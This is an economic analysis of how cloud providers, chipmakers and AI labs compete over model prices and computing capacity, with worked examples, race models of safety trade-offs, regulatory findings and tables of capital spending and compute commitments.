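| Situation | Model fee | Cloud's charge | Customer pays | Units sold | Cloud's profit |
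|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive model | 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Cheap model | 1 | 5.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 | 12.25 |
| Cheap model, capacity fixed at 2 units | 1 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Expensive model, cloud receives a quarter of the fee | 4 | 3.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| Cheap model, cloud receives a quarter of the fee | 1 | 5.375 | 6.375 | 3.625 | 13.14 |

The third row describes a shortage of computing power. The cloud provider cannot sell more than 2 units, so it raises its charge to 7, the level at which customers want exactly 2. This increase of 3 cancels out the lab's fee cut of 3, so customers still pay 8 in total.

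In the last two rows, the cloud provider also receives a quarter of the model fee. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue and the stakes that some clouds own in labs work similarly. The provider now loses income when the fee falls, so its gain from the cheaper model drops from 8.25 to about 6.9. With a half share, the gain would be about 5.1. In this example, the provider prefers a cheaper model at any share below 100%. A share of what the lab earns on other clouds would weaken that preference further, because those sales bring the provider no computing business.

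This result depends mainly on two assumptions, one of which is that the cloud provider can set its own charge. If competition from rival clouds pushed that charge down to 2, the provider would make no profit whatever the model cost, and customers would keep all the savings. Spolsky made fun of Sun Microsystems, which sold hardware, for promoting software that made both hardware and software interchangeable and left Sun with nothing to charge a premium for.

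The other assumption is that a cheaper model needs as much computing for each answer as before. Some models are cheap because they use fewer chips per answer. Each answer then brings the cloud provider less business, so the provider gains only if customers ask for many more answers.

### What happened when cheap models arrived

Investors worried about this in January 2025, when the Chinese lab DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons through a problem before answering. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview. DeepSeek also reported very low training costs, though later analysts doubted the figures. Marco Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, reports in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) that Nvidia, the main supplier of AI chips, lost 17 per cent of its market value between 24 and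 27 January. Microsoft fell 2.1 per cent and Amazon barely moved.

Demand did not fall. Nvidia's revenue rose from $44 billion in the quarter to April 2025 to $82 billion in the same quarter a year later. Weekly use of OpenRouter grew from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. Taboga sees this as an instance of the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases demand so much that total consumption rises. But cheap models are not the only cause, because customers also moved to reasoning models and agents over the same period, and these use many more tokens per task.

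In July 2026 another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3. It performed nearly as well as the leading models and cost nearly as much to use, so investors learned that there was a new supplier but learned little about how much computing AI would need. Between 15 and 17 July, shares in the Chinese labs Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35 per cent and 17 per cent respectively. Shares in Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large cloud and consumer businesses, each fell by about 1 per cent.

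This is consistent with a new model mainly hurting companies that have little else to sell. But chip shares also fell more widely over the same days, fighting resumed between the United States and Iran, and Taboga does not claim to have isolated the effect of Kimi K3. The American cloud providers' shares fell too, Microsoft's by 0.5 per cent and Amazon's by 3 per cent, so investors may have thought that more competition among models would not hurt cloud providers, but not that it would help them.

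### Do the companies act on the theory?

Almost any low price looks like a company's attempt to make a complement (a product used with its own) cheaper, so the theory is useful only where it explains behavior that ordinary motives, such as pleasing customers or saving money, do not.

#### Hosting open-weight models

The big clouds list open-weight models beside closed ones, which gives customers a cheap alternative and pressures the labs to lower their fees. A cloud provider that wasn't trying to lower those fees would still list open-weight models, because customers want them. Some need to train a model further on their own data, and others need to keep it on their own machines. Taboga points out that Microsoft now supports Linux on Azure, although it once fought the free operating system.

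Paying to develop an open-weight model is stronger evidence than hosting one that a cloud provider wants models to be cheap, because the developer gives up much of its power to charge for the model. Amazon has done this with Ergo, its coding model, and Google with Gemma, a family of small models. But OpenAI, which rents computing power from others, has also released open-weight models. Taboga sees the American releases partly as a response to Chinese competition, which would give a lab and a cloud provider the same reason to release them.

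#### Selling cheap in-house models

Amazon launched its Nova models on Bedrock in late 2024, and they are at the cheap end of the catalogue, according to the French technology site Clubic. Microsoft unveiled seven new models in its in-house MAI line in June 2026. These models put pressure on the labs to lower their prices, as the theory predicts.

Having their own models also saves cloud providers money. In the worked example, a cloud provider with its own model pays no fee. It charges 6, sells 4 units and earns 16, before the cost of training the model. Cournot recognized that one owner of both products would charge less in total than two separate owners, and that both the owner and the customers would be better off. A cloud provider would therefore want its own model even if it did not want to weaken the labs. Low prices may also simply reflect quality, since a developer whose models lag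 cannot charge a premium for them.

These explanations would work less well for a cloud provider that matched the best labs and still sold its model near cost. Google comes closest, since it charged about half as much for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as Anthropic did for Claude Opus 4.8. But Google designs its own chips, so its costs may be lower.

#### Routing requests to cheaper models

Clubic reported in April 2026 that AWS plans to have its platform pick a model for each request. Claude might handle reasoning, GPT might handle planning, and a cheaper model might handle code completion. AWS chief executive Matt Garman expects this approach to become the norm.

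Routing makes models interchangeable to the customer, as the strategy requires. Clubic infers that Amazon could send some requests to Nova and others to rival companies' models, so a customer might use Nova without choosing it. That worry is reasonable, but Clubic gives no evidence that Amazon has done this. Customers also have a reason to want routing, because it cuts their bills. OpenRouter offers a form of it without running a cloud.

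It would be much better evidence that a cloud provider favours its own model if its router sent work there when a rival's model was cheaper and just as good. Customers could check for this by sending the same requests through the router and directly to each model. They also have a safety reason to compare the models, because the router may choose one they haven't tested. An insurer that has checked how Claude summarises injury claims still doesn't know how the router's other models would summarise them.

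#### Nvidia's open models

Nvidia sells the chips that models run on, so models are a complement for it too. It publishes a family of open-weight models called Nemotron, along with the training data and methods for some of them. In July 2026, eight days after the release of Kimi K3, Nvidia and a large group of American technology companies signed an open letter supporting open weights.

Nvidia might instead build models because it wants to be in the model business itself. Semafor's *Amazon takes a jab at Nvidia over chips shift* (2026) describes Nvidia moving into AI products for businesses while Amazon moves into chips, each trying to control as many layers as it can. But that doesn't explain well why Nvidia publishes its methods, which help competitors build their own models. Someone who uses the methods to train a model needs chips, and will probably buy or rent Nvidia's. Of the four kinds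 of conduct, publishing the methods fits the theory best. The letter is weaker evidence, because most American labs signed it too, including some whose fees would fall if open models spread.

### Swapping the model while staying with the cloud

The strategy works only if customers cannot easily leave the provider's cloud. In an article for ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Javaid Sofi argues that Satya Nadella's advice to keep models replaceable omits this point. Sofi thinks the advice is sound, but observes that a company usually builds the systems around a model with its cloud provider's storage and tools. The more it builds, the harder it becomes to switch providers, whichever model it uses.

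Microsoft profits from cheap models. Azure, its cloud platform, brought in more than $75 billion in the 2025 financial year, while one estimate puts Microsoft's revenue from Copilot, its AI assistant, at $2 billion to $4 billion a year. Sofi compares the move to MS-DOS, with models taking the place of the PC. He also uses Nadella's comparison with outsourced manufacturing to argue against him. Chinese workers received about 1 per cent of the price of an iPhone 7, while Apple, which owned the design and the customer relationship, received 42 per cent. If models become interchangeable, AI labs could end up like the factories, with a small share of the revenue.

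#### What the UK regulator found

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) finished a market investigation into cloud services in July 2025. It found that Amazon and Microsoft both had significant market power. Each received up to 40 per cent of British customers' spending on cloud services, according to the CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026).

The investigation identified several reasons why customers stay with a cloud provider. Providers charged customers egress fees to move their data out of a cloud. Services on different clouds worked poorly together, so moving an application could mean rewriting it. Microsoft also charged Amazon and Google much more for some of its software than it charged customers on Azure, which made that software more expensive to run on rival clouds.

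In March 2026 the CMA accepted voluntary changes from Amazon and Microsoft. Both agreed to waive egress fees for at least 180 days for customers who switch, and to connect their data centres directly to rivals' data centres. The CMA saw no material progress on Microsoft's licensing, and opened a separate investigation into the company's business software.

At the six-month check, the CMA concluded that AWS and Microsoft had made switching easier but had more to do (Stanciuc, *UK watchdog says AWS and Microsoft must do more*, 2026). The CMA wants customers to be able to manage logins and access across several clouds and to move systems between them without extra hurdles. In November it asked developers for evidence on both problems (CMA, *Business software and cloud services*, 2026).

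The CMA also proposed in October to give Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which would let the regulator impose rules on the company's conduct. One of its early questions would be whether customers can freely choose AI tools other than Copilot. It expects to decide by February 2027.

#### The European rules

The European Union has made switching cloud providers a legal right. Under its Data Act, providers must help customers move and must remove technical and contractual obstacles, Sofi explains. From January 2027, they may no longer charge customers for taking data out. The Act will do less for a company whose software depends on functions that only one cloud offers, because someone still has to rebuild that software.

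#### The clouds' reply

Amazon and Microsoft say customers have plenty of choice. Amazon points to more than 100 models on Bedrock and to tools that let customers build an agent on AWS and run it on another cloud. It says it dropped data-transfer charges for departing customers in 2024 and has cut prices at least 161 times since launching AWS. It also names new competitors, including CoreWeave and Nebius. Microsoft says the cloud market "remains intensely competitive", according to City AM's *CMA launches investigation into Microsoft amid cloud contract crackdown*.

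Sofi's complaint is that customers can change everything except the cloud, and a choice of 100 models on Bedrock does not address it. Falling prices are weak evidence of competition when the cost of computing is falling too. New companies that rent out chips can compete for AI work without offering the databases and login systems that keep existing customers on their current cloud.

Amazon's best argument is that AI makes it easier to switch clouds. A customer can now ask a coding model to rewrite software built for one cloud so that it runs on another. The CMA expects such tools to reduce the work "at least to a degree". If the tools become good enough, clouds will become more interchangeable, and cheap models will no longer earn cloud providers the profits in the worked example.

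AI labs would welcome cheap computing because it is a complement to their models. Anthropic and OpenAI already sell Claude and GPT on three clouds, which lets customers switch clouds without changing models.

### What cheap and open models do to safety

A lower price lets more people use a model, including people who want to misuse it. If the model is closed, whoever runs the service can still filter requests and suspend accounts. A lower price may also leave labs with less money for safety work. In the worked example, the lab's revenue, which has to fund both training and testing before release, falls by more than half. The cloud provider gains more than the lab loses, but the strategy gives the provider no reason to take over the testing.

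Open weights take more control away from the developer. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer cannot see the prompts, withdraw the model or force anyone to install a safer version. The user can switch off any separate filter and train the model further to weaken its refusals. If the developer discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can do little more than publish a warning.

In exchange, independent researchers can run any test on the weights without asking permission, study the calculations inside the model and check one another's results on an identical copy. With a closed model, they depend on the access the lab allows. Defenders benefit too, as Hugging Face did when it used GLM-5.2 to analyse an attack after commercial models had refused. But outside scrutiny makes a model safer only if someone carries it out and users act on the findings. Taboga notes that running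 a model on trusted machines does not remove risks already in its weights.

The largest open models are so big that the companies hosting them keep some control over their use. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far more than an ordinary computer can hold. Moonshot itself had to stop taking new subscribers within days because it lacked the computing power to serve them. Most people who want to use such a model need a host with a data centre, and that host can filter their requests or refuse to serve them.

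## How does a race to sell computing power differ from a race to build the best model?

Cloud providers race to build data centres and labs race to build the best model, but the two races reward companies differently. The company with the best model may take most of the customers, whereas any company with working data centres has computing power to sell. This difference affects how much safety each company will give up to get ahead.

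### Why teams cut safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

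A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds. Armstrong and his colleagues call e "enmity", which for a company is the loss from coming second.

Suppose that there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

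s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose complete safety. With μ = 1, the formula gives these results:

| Teams | Loss from coming second (e) | Safety chosen | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 75% |

If two teams would each lose everything by coming second, they accept a 50% chance of disaster, but if they would lose only half, they take no risk at all. Adding teams raises the risk, because each team is less likely to win and so its precautions are less likely to matter.

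Information about rivals can also increase the danger. If two teams with e = 1 can see each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. AI labs can see a good deal of each other's progress through public leaderboards and benchmarks.

The model leaves out ordinary commercial reasons for caution. A company whose AI agent deletes a customer's records may lose that customer long before any catastrophe, so it has a reason to take care even when it is behind in the race.

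### Effort depends on the gap between winning and losing

A simpler contest shows how the gap between the winner's and loser's payoffs affects spending. Two companies compete, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. If the winner gets 100 and the loser 0, each company spends 25. Spending 1 more would then raise a company's chance of winning from 50 to about 51 per cent. That increase is worth 0.98, slightly less than it costs.

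If the winner instead gets 60 and the loser 40, the total prize is still 100, but each company spends only 5. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) gives a company's spending in this kind of contest as r × p(1 − p) × D, where D is the gap between winning and losing, p is the company's chance of winning, and r measures how strongly spending affects the odds. With r = 1 and two equal companies, each spends a quarter of the gap.

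Commoditization can shrink the gap between finishing first and finishing second. If customers can easily switch to whichever model is newest or cheapest, the first lab to finish doesn't keep them for long, so the second still has a business. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the *Precipice* model to another way of shrinking the gap, in which labs promise in advance to share very large profits if they win.

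The economist Li Gan (2026) estimates how large the effect could be in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, which models three labs during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under the paper's assumptions, the labs put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and the period lasts 18 months. If arriving early has half as much effect on who wins the commercial prize, they put in only 8 per cent, the period lasts about 29 months, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 per cent.

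Gan took the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to spend half their computing on research. These figures are therefore not forecasts, but the model does allow a comparison of motives. A racing lab accepts one more month of delay only if that month lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by about 0.083. The contest accounts for 0.075 of this, and the rest comes from impatience and from each lab counting only its own share of the danger.

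Smaller profits may also make it easier for companies to stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each firm would rather stop advancing as long as its rivals stop too. If firms can't clearly see whether their rivals have stopped, each keeps going in the hope that another will give up first. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) finds that two firms race when the hazard is low, but may either race or hold each other to a slower pace when it is intermediate.

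However, commoditization can also widen the gap. As older models get cheaper, the lab with the second-best model may lose more than the lab with the best. Suppose the winner still gets 60 but the loser gets 10 instead of 40. The gap grows from 20 to 50, and each company spends 12.5 instead of 5. The present market resembles this case, since customers pay a premium for the newest models and little for last year's. An executive who expects all models to become commodities may therefore lose interest in the race even though the labs have more reason to compete.

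### A race to build capacity

Now suppose that companies sell only computing power, and that each unit costs 10 to build. The price depends on how much they build in total, Q:

price = 100 − Q

A company that builds q units makes a profit of q(90 − B − q) if its rivals build B units in total. Its profit is highest when q = (90 − B)/2. A single seller therefore builds 45 units, two sellers build 30 each, and four build 18 each.

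| Sellers | Total built | Price | Profit per seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 55 | 2,025 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 900 |
| 4 | 72 | 28 | 324 |

More competition means more data centres and lower prices, because each seller ignores the income its rivals lose when it adds capacity. A company that builds slightly less than its rivals sells slightly less, but it doesn't lose everything. It also wants to build less when its rivals build more, whereas a team in the *Precipice* model has a reason to cut safety when it sees its rivals do so.

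When models get cheaper, companies build more computing capacity. If the fee for the model falls by 20 per unit, customers can pay 20 more for the computing, and its price becomes 120 − Q. Four sellers then build 88 units instead of 72. A cloud provider that expects models to become commodities could therefore spend less on its own models and more on data centres.

### When the capacity model fails

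This calm result requires companies to know what demand will be, but they have to order chips and secure power long before customers arrive. If demand turns out 20 lower than the four sellers expected, their 72 units sell for 8 each, less than they cost to build. The companies can't recover what they spent on building, so they will be keen to fill the machines with whatever work they can find.

Building should slow down as capacity grows. *AI for AI* (2026) models an owner of power plants that supply data centres, and finds that new plants lower the price earned on existing ones. In the model, the owner eventually invests less even while demand is still rising, partly because less time is left to earn the money back. A company that mainly fears losing customers to a rival may not slow down in this way.

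The model also assumes that companies build at the same time. If one of two sellers can build first, it does best by building 45 units, because its rival will then build only 22.5. The early builder makes about 1,013 and the late one about 506, so coming second is now a large disadvantage, as it is in a race to build the best model. If both try to build first and each builds 45 units, the price falls to 10 and neither makes any profit.

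Scarce power has a similar effect. Suppose there is only enough electricity for 50 units in total. The price stays at 50 however much the companies want to build, and each grid connection that one company gets is unavailable to the others. Amazon already faces a shortage. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that even $220 billion of capital spending would not meet all of this year's demand, according to Boston 25 News' *Amazon delivers disappointing 3Q results and offers cautious outlook for holiday period*.

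### How selling computing can still cost safety

#### Listing models quickly

Clouds that sell the same models can compete on how soon they offer them. On 9 June 2026, AWS announced Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock within minutes of Anthropic's own announcement. Customers had to agree to share their data with Anthropic, and AWS explained in its announcement how to turn sharing on. But AWS had not yet published the rule that a company could use to stop its own staff from turning it on, according to the security research firm Securosis. A single request could change the setting for a whole account, and security teams had no warning.

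Other models took longer, or at least may have:

| Model | Cloud | Lab's launch | Cloud's listing | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Amazon Bedrock | 9 June 2026 | 9 June | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Amazon Bedrock | 1 September 2026 | By 29 October | At most 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Amazon Bedrock | 3 September 2026 | By 29 October | At most 56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Google Cloud | 3 September 2026 | 21 October, in private preview | 48 |
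| Claude Opus 5.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 22 September 2026 | By 29 October | At most 37 |

The upper limits come from Amazon's quarterly results (2026), which list the models added to Bedrock but not when each was added, so any of them could have arrived on the day it launched. OpenAI also plans to put GPT-6.2 Cyber, a cybersecurity model, on Bedrock the day it launches, according to MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils Ergo AI Model and Agent Security Tools at AWS re:Invent* (2026).

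The time between a model's launch and its listing on a cloud platform doesn't prove how carefully the provider checked it. A lab can share a model with the provider before launch, which allows checks even when the delay is short. Google had Astra 48 days after launch because that was when OpenAI announced that it would sell its models there. But a provider that promises a same-day listing has to finish its own tests, filters and customer controls by a date the lab chooses. If it finds a problem the night before, it must delay while its rivals go ahead or list the model anyway.

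#### Dropping conditions

A cloud provider with spare machines loses money whenever it turns a customer away. In the four-seller example, each unit has already cost 10 to build and would sell for 28, so refusing a customer who wants one unit loses the full 28. If the same model is available on three clouds and one provider asks fewer questions about its use, some customers will go there.

A lab can limit this competition by setting the same condition on every cloud platform that hosts its model. Anthropic set the data-sharing condition for Fable 5, and AWS applied it even though it weakened one of Bedrock's main selling points. Securosis thought customers who had chosen Bedrock to keep their data away from model developers had lost what they were paying for. When a cloud provider hosts an open-weight model, the lab's only conditions are those in the licence.

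#### Selling more capacity than there is

In early 2025, Bedrock's customers repeatedly got error messages and sometimes waited weeks for the computing power they needed, according to The Information's *How Six AWS Engineers Rebuilt Bedrock to Challenge Microsoft*. If a customer's software sends a failed request to another model, that can be a safety problem because the customer may never have tested that model. Routers can create the same problem.

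Safety checks, such as scanning each answer for signs of misuse, use computing power that could otherwise serve paying customers, so a shortage makes them more expensive. An oversold cloud provider therefore has a reason to check less, though none of the reports about Bedrock's early problems mentions Amazon doing so.

### Are the clouds' own models insurance or a second race?

Google, Microsoft and Amazon all have programmes to build frontier models, which they would have little reason to do if they cared only about selling computing power. One explanation is that having a reasonably good model of its own makes a provider safer if a lab raises its fees or takes its business elsewhere. A provider that wants a model for this reason can stop improving it once it is good enough, whereas a company racing to build the best model has to keep going for as long as its rivals do.

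Google is clearly racing to build the best model. Gemini was already among the leading closed models when Google began selling OpenAI's, and a company that only wanted protection from the labs would not need models as good as theirs.

Microsoft's motives are mixed. In *Microsoft 2.5*, Foley (2026) reports that Ali Farhadi, who leads the company's Superintelligence team, describes building frontier models as part of a long-term mission of self-sufficiency. That sounds like insurance for a company that has relied on OpenAI. On 17 November 2026 Microsoft released several specialised models and promoted them largely on price. It says MAI Code 2 achieves 96 per cent of Claude Opus 5.5's performance at 5 per cent of the cost. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* cautions that the comparisons use selected benchmarks and that the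 prices may include promotional discounts.

But Microsoft is also working on a general-purpose frontier model. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, told employees in October that Microsoft had a stronger base model than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had trained it with a quarter of the computing power, according to Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute*. The model, MAI-Base-2, has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 80 billion of them at a time, 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026) reports.

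Suleyman's claim rests on Microsoft's private tests of how well each model predicts patterns in information. A better base model may not lead to a better product, because it has been through only the first stage of training. OpenAI had also already released newer models than GPT-5.6. Suleyman said that Microsoft had compared the models "privately and confidentially", using technical information it had about OpenAI's. Microsoft therefore knows more about a rival's capability than most competitors would, and in the *Precipice* model such knowledge can make a close race more dangerous.

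Amazon looks more like a buyer of insurance, although some of its executives talk as if it were racing to build the best model. *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's AI models and chips, said in June that the company's models "haven't been at the frontier" and that he hoped to close the gap within a year. The next month, according to *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026), Amazon began retiring most of its Nova models to concentrate on one frontier model, due at its re:Invent conference.

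That model was apparently Ergo, which Amazon released at the conference on 1 December. It beat the other open-weight models in Amazon's internal evaluations but fell short of the latest closed ones. On one software-engineering test, it scored 65.4, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 85.3. Mike Gualtieri, an analyst at Forrester, said that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone" (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*).

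Amazon's terms for giving Ergo away suggest that the company wants to sell computing power. A company that sells access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Amazon if its corporate group earns more than $20 million a year, according to IBTimes Australia's *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* (2026). A small company can therefore build a product on Ergo for free, while Microsoft or Google would have to negotiate before selling access to it. Amazon also uses Ergo to show how fast its Trainium chips can run a large model.

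DeSantis says Amazon went quiet because it needed time to prepare to release models "at the pace that we know is important", and that more models are coming (Khaleej Times, *Amazon joins frontier AI race with surprise launch*, 2026). If Amazon keeps releasing models at the labs' pace, "insurance" will no longer be an accurate description of its work.

A cloud company that builds its own model as insurance can speed up the race even if it never intends to win. If a business can get nearly the same coding help from Microsoft at a twentieth of the price, Anthropic has to release something better to keep charging more. A company that is behind may also be tempted to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and they also responded to their opponent's last move. People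 playing a game have far less to lose than Microsoft or Amazon, so the result is better evidence that the temptation exists than of how often a company would give in to it.

A cloud provider that catches up with the labs adds another competitor. When Gan's model goes from three equal labs to four, each lab raises the share of its computing that goes into capability research from 50 to 95 per cent, the model's maximum, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 81 per cent. If each new lab adds a fixed amount of danger, the labs may put less into research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, from one lab to five.

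## Does the data-centre buildout speed up frontier AI anyway?

A cloud provider that isn't competing to build the best model can still speed up the competition by renting machines to the labs that are. Oracle, the clearest example, has no frontier model of its own but has contracts worth about $300 billion to supply OpenAI with computing power.

The argument that the buildout speeds up frontier AI rests on three premises:

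1. Progress at the frontier depends on computing power.
2. The hyperscalers supply labs with more computing power than they could otherwise get.
3. The effect does not depend on why a hyperscaler builds.

If all three hold, an executive who builds data centres because he thinks models are becoming commodities speeds up frontier AI as much as one who wants the best model. The evidence mostly supports this, but the effect is smaller than the spending suggests, because labs could have got some of the machines in other ways.

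### How much the clouds are building

Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on things a company will use for years, here mostly buildings, chips and power equipment. A provider's backlog is the revenue it has yet to earn from contracts customers have already signed.

| Company | 2025 capex | 2026 capex | Guidance beyond 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic's share of backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128 billion | About $220 billion | "Meaningfully more" in 2027 | 45–50% |
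| Microsoft | About $118 billion | $175 billion forecast in July | Free cash flow to stay positive in the year to June 2027 | 30–40% |
| Alphabet (Google) | About $91 billion | $195–205 billion | To "increase significantly" in 2027 | About 40% |
| Oracle (years to the following May) | About $50 billion planned | $90–95 billion | Peak in the years to May 2027 and May 2028, then a fall | About 45%, from OpenAI alone |

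Amazon's totals are from D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026), Alphabet's guidance from TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*, and Oracle's from Sawalka's *How Will Oracle's Heavy AI Spending Shape the Stock's Cash Flow Trend?* The 2025 figures for Microsoft, Alphabet and Oracle are from the companies' earlier reports and guidance.

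Together the four plan to spend nearly $690 billion in 2026, about three-quarters more than in 2025. Some of this is not for AI, since Amazon's total includes robots and satellites.

Microsoft will probably miss its forecast. It spent $118.1 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and, according to Asianet Newsable's *MSFT Stock Gains 3% After-Hours As AI Demand Powers Q1 Cloud Revenue*, expects to spend about $50 billion in the last three, for a total of about $168 billion. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that Microsoft blamed other companies for delivering capacity late and said its plans had not changed.

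Two AI labs account for much of the backlog. The shares for Amazon, Microsoft and Google are second-quarter estimates by the investment bank Jefferies, reported in Business Today's *Who is really paying for the AI boom?*. 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* reports that Amazon's cloud backlog had reached $578 billion by the end of September. If the two labs account for 45 to 50 per cent of that, they would owe Amazon $260 billion to $290 billion. Oracle's share is OpenAI's $300 billion commitment divided by Oracle's total backlog of $664 billion. It is probably a little high because Oracle has already delivered some of the capacity.

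### What the labs have ordered

Companies often measure these deals in gigawatts of electrical power, because power limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is enough for about 750,000 American homes, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI燒錢有盡頭？*

| Lab and supplier | Commitment | Capacity announced |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Oracle | About $300 billion | 4.5 GW |
| OpenAI and Microsoft | $250 billion | Not stated in gigawatts |
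| OpenAI and Amazon | About $138 billion | About 2 GW of Trainium chips, from 2027 |
| Anthropic and Amazon | At least $110 billion through 2036 | Up to 5 GW |
| Anthropic and Google | At least $114.5 billion through 2033 | More than 1 GW in 2026 |
| Anthropic and Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | Up to 1 GW |

Anthropic's minimums come from its prospectus, as Hindustan Times reports. OpenAI's sums are less certain because they come from a ledger of contracts in a minor source, AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026). OpenAI's figure for Amazon is the ledger's $248 billion for both labs minus Anthropic's minimum. Amazon (2026) announced the gigawatts for its two deals in its first-quarter results, and the other companies announced theirs in 2025.

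The labs may not be able to keep all of these promises. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) cites an October Financial Times report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, not the $70 billion that had circulated earlier. The ledger puts OpenAI's total commitments at $730 billion, almost fifteen times that revenue.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter was running at about $46 billion a year. Estimates of its total commitments range from $518 billion to $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cautions that the higher figure includes both fixed commitments and spending that may never happen.

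### Does progress depend on computing power?

Labs need computing power for both training and experiments. Training includes pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a program adjusts the model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Labs also run many experiments on smaller models to find out which methods are worth using on a large one.

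Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power behind AI, estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train the largest models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. At fourfold a year, it doubles every six months. At that rate, a lab that lost half its computing power would have about as much as it had six months earlier.

Better algorithms also drive progress. Epoch's researchers estimated that the computing power language models need to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is equivalent to 1.5 doublings of computing power a year, while actual growth in computing power adds 2 doublings. On these figures, growth in computing power accounts for a little under three-fifths of the combined gain.

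The effects of more computing and better algorithms are hard to separate, because labs need computing to discover better algorithms. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, including about $5 billion on research and development. Only a minority of that $5 billion paid for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released.

GPT-5 seems to contradict the premise that better models need more computing power. OpenAI released it in August 2025, six months after GPT-4.5, and it was the better model, but Epoch thinks it probably took less computing power to train. In Epoch's view, OpenAI could gain more from extra reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from pre-training a larger one, and did not have time to do both at full scale. Epoch expected later models to need more computing power again.

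A new method can let a lab build a better model with less training, at least once. But OpenAI signed its $250 billion commitment to Azure two months after releasing GPT-5, so it had not concluded that it needed less computing overall.

### How much of the capacity goes to research?

New data centres advance frontier research directly only when labs use them for it, and much of the capacity serves customers. Andy Jassy told investors in October that inference accounts for "well over" half of AWS's AI revenue, Millward reports. The labs divide their own computing differently:

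| | Serving paying customers | Free use | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About 30%, including free use | – | About 70% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | At most 5% | At least 51% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | At most 7% | At least 66% |

Epoch estimated the OpenAI row by cost, and Tom's Hardware estimated the others from Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic's bill for training, research and internal use rose from $1.2 billion to $5.9 billion in one year, growing much faster than its bill for serving customers.

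Jassy's statement is compatible with these figures, because most AWS customers do not train frontier models. In the second quarter AWS's AI revenue was running at just over $25 billion a year, about 15 per cent of all AWS revenue, according to Business Today's *The AI reality check*. Jefferies estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic supplied 6 per cent of all AWS revenue, or about $10 billion a year.

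If the labs used a third of that $10 billion for inference, and AWS's other AI customers did only inference, then inference would account for about $18 billion of the $25 billion, or 73 per cent. This is only a rough check, because Jassy was speaking a quarter later and Jefferies expected the labs' share of AWS revenue to at least double by then.

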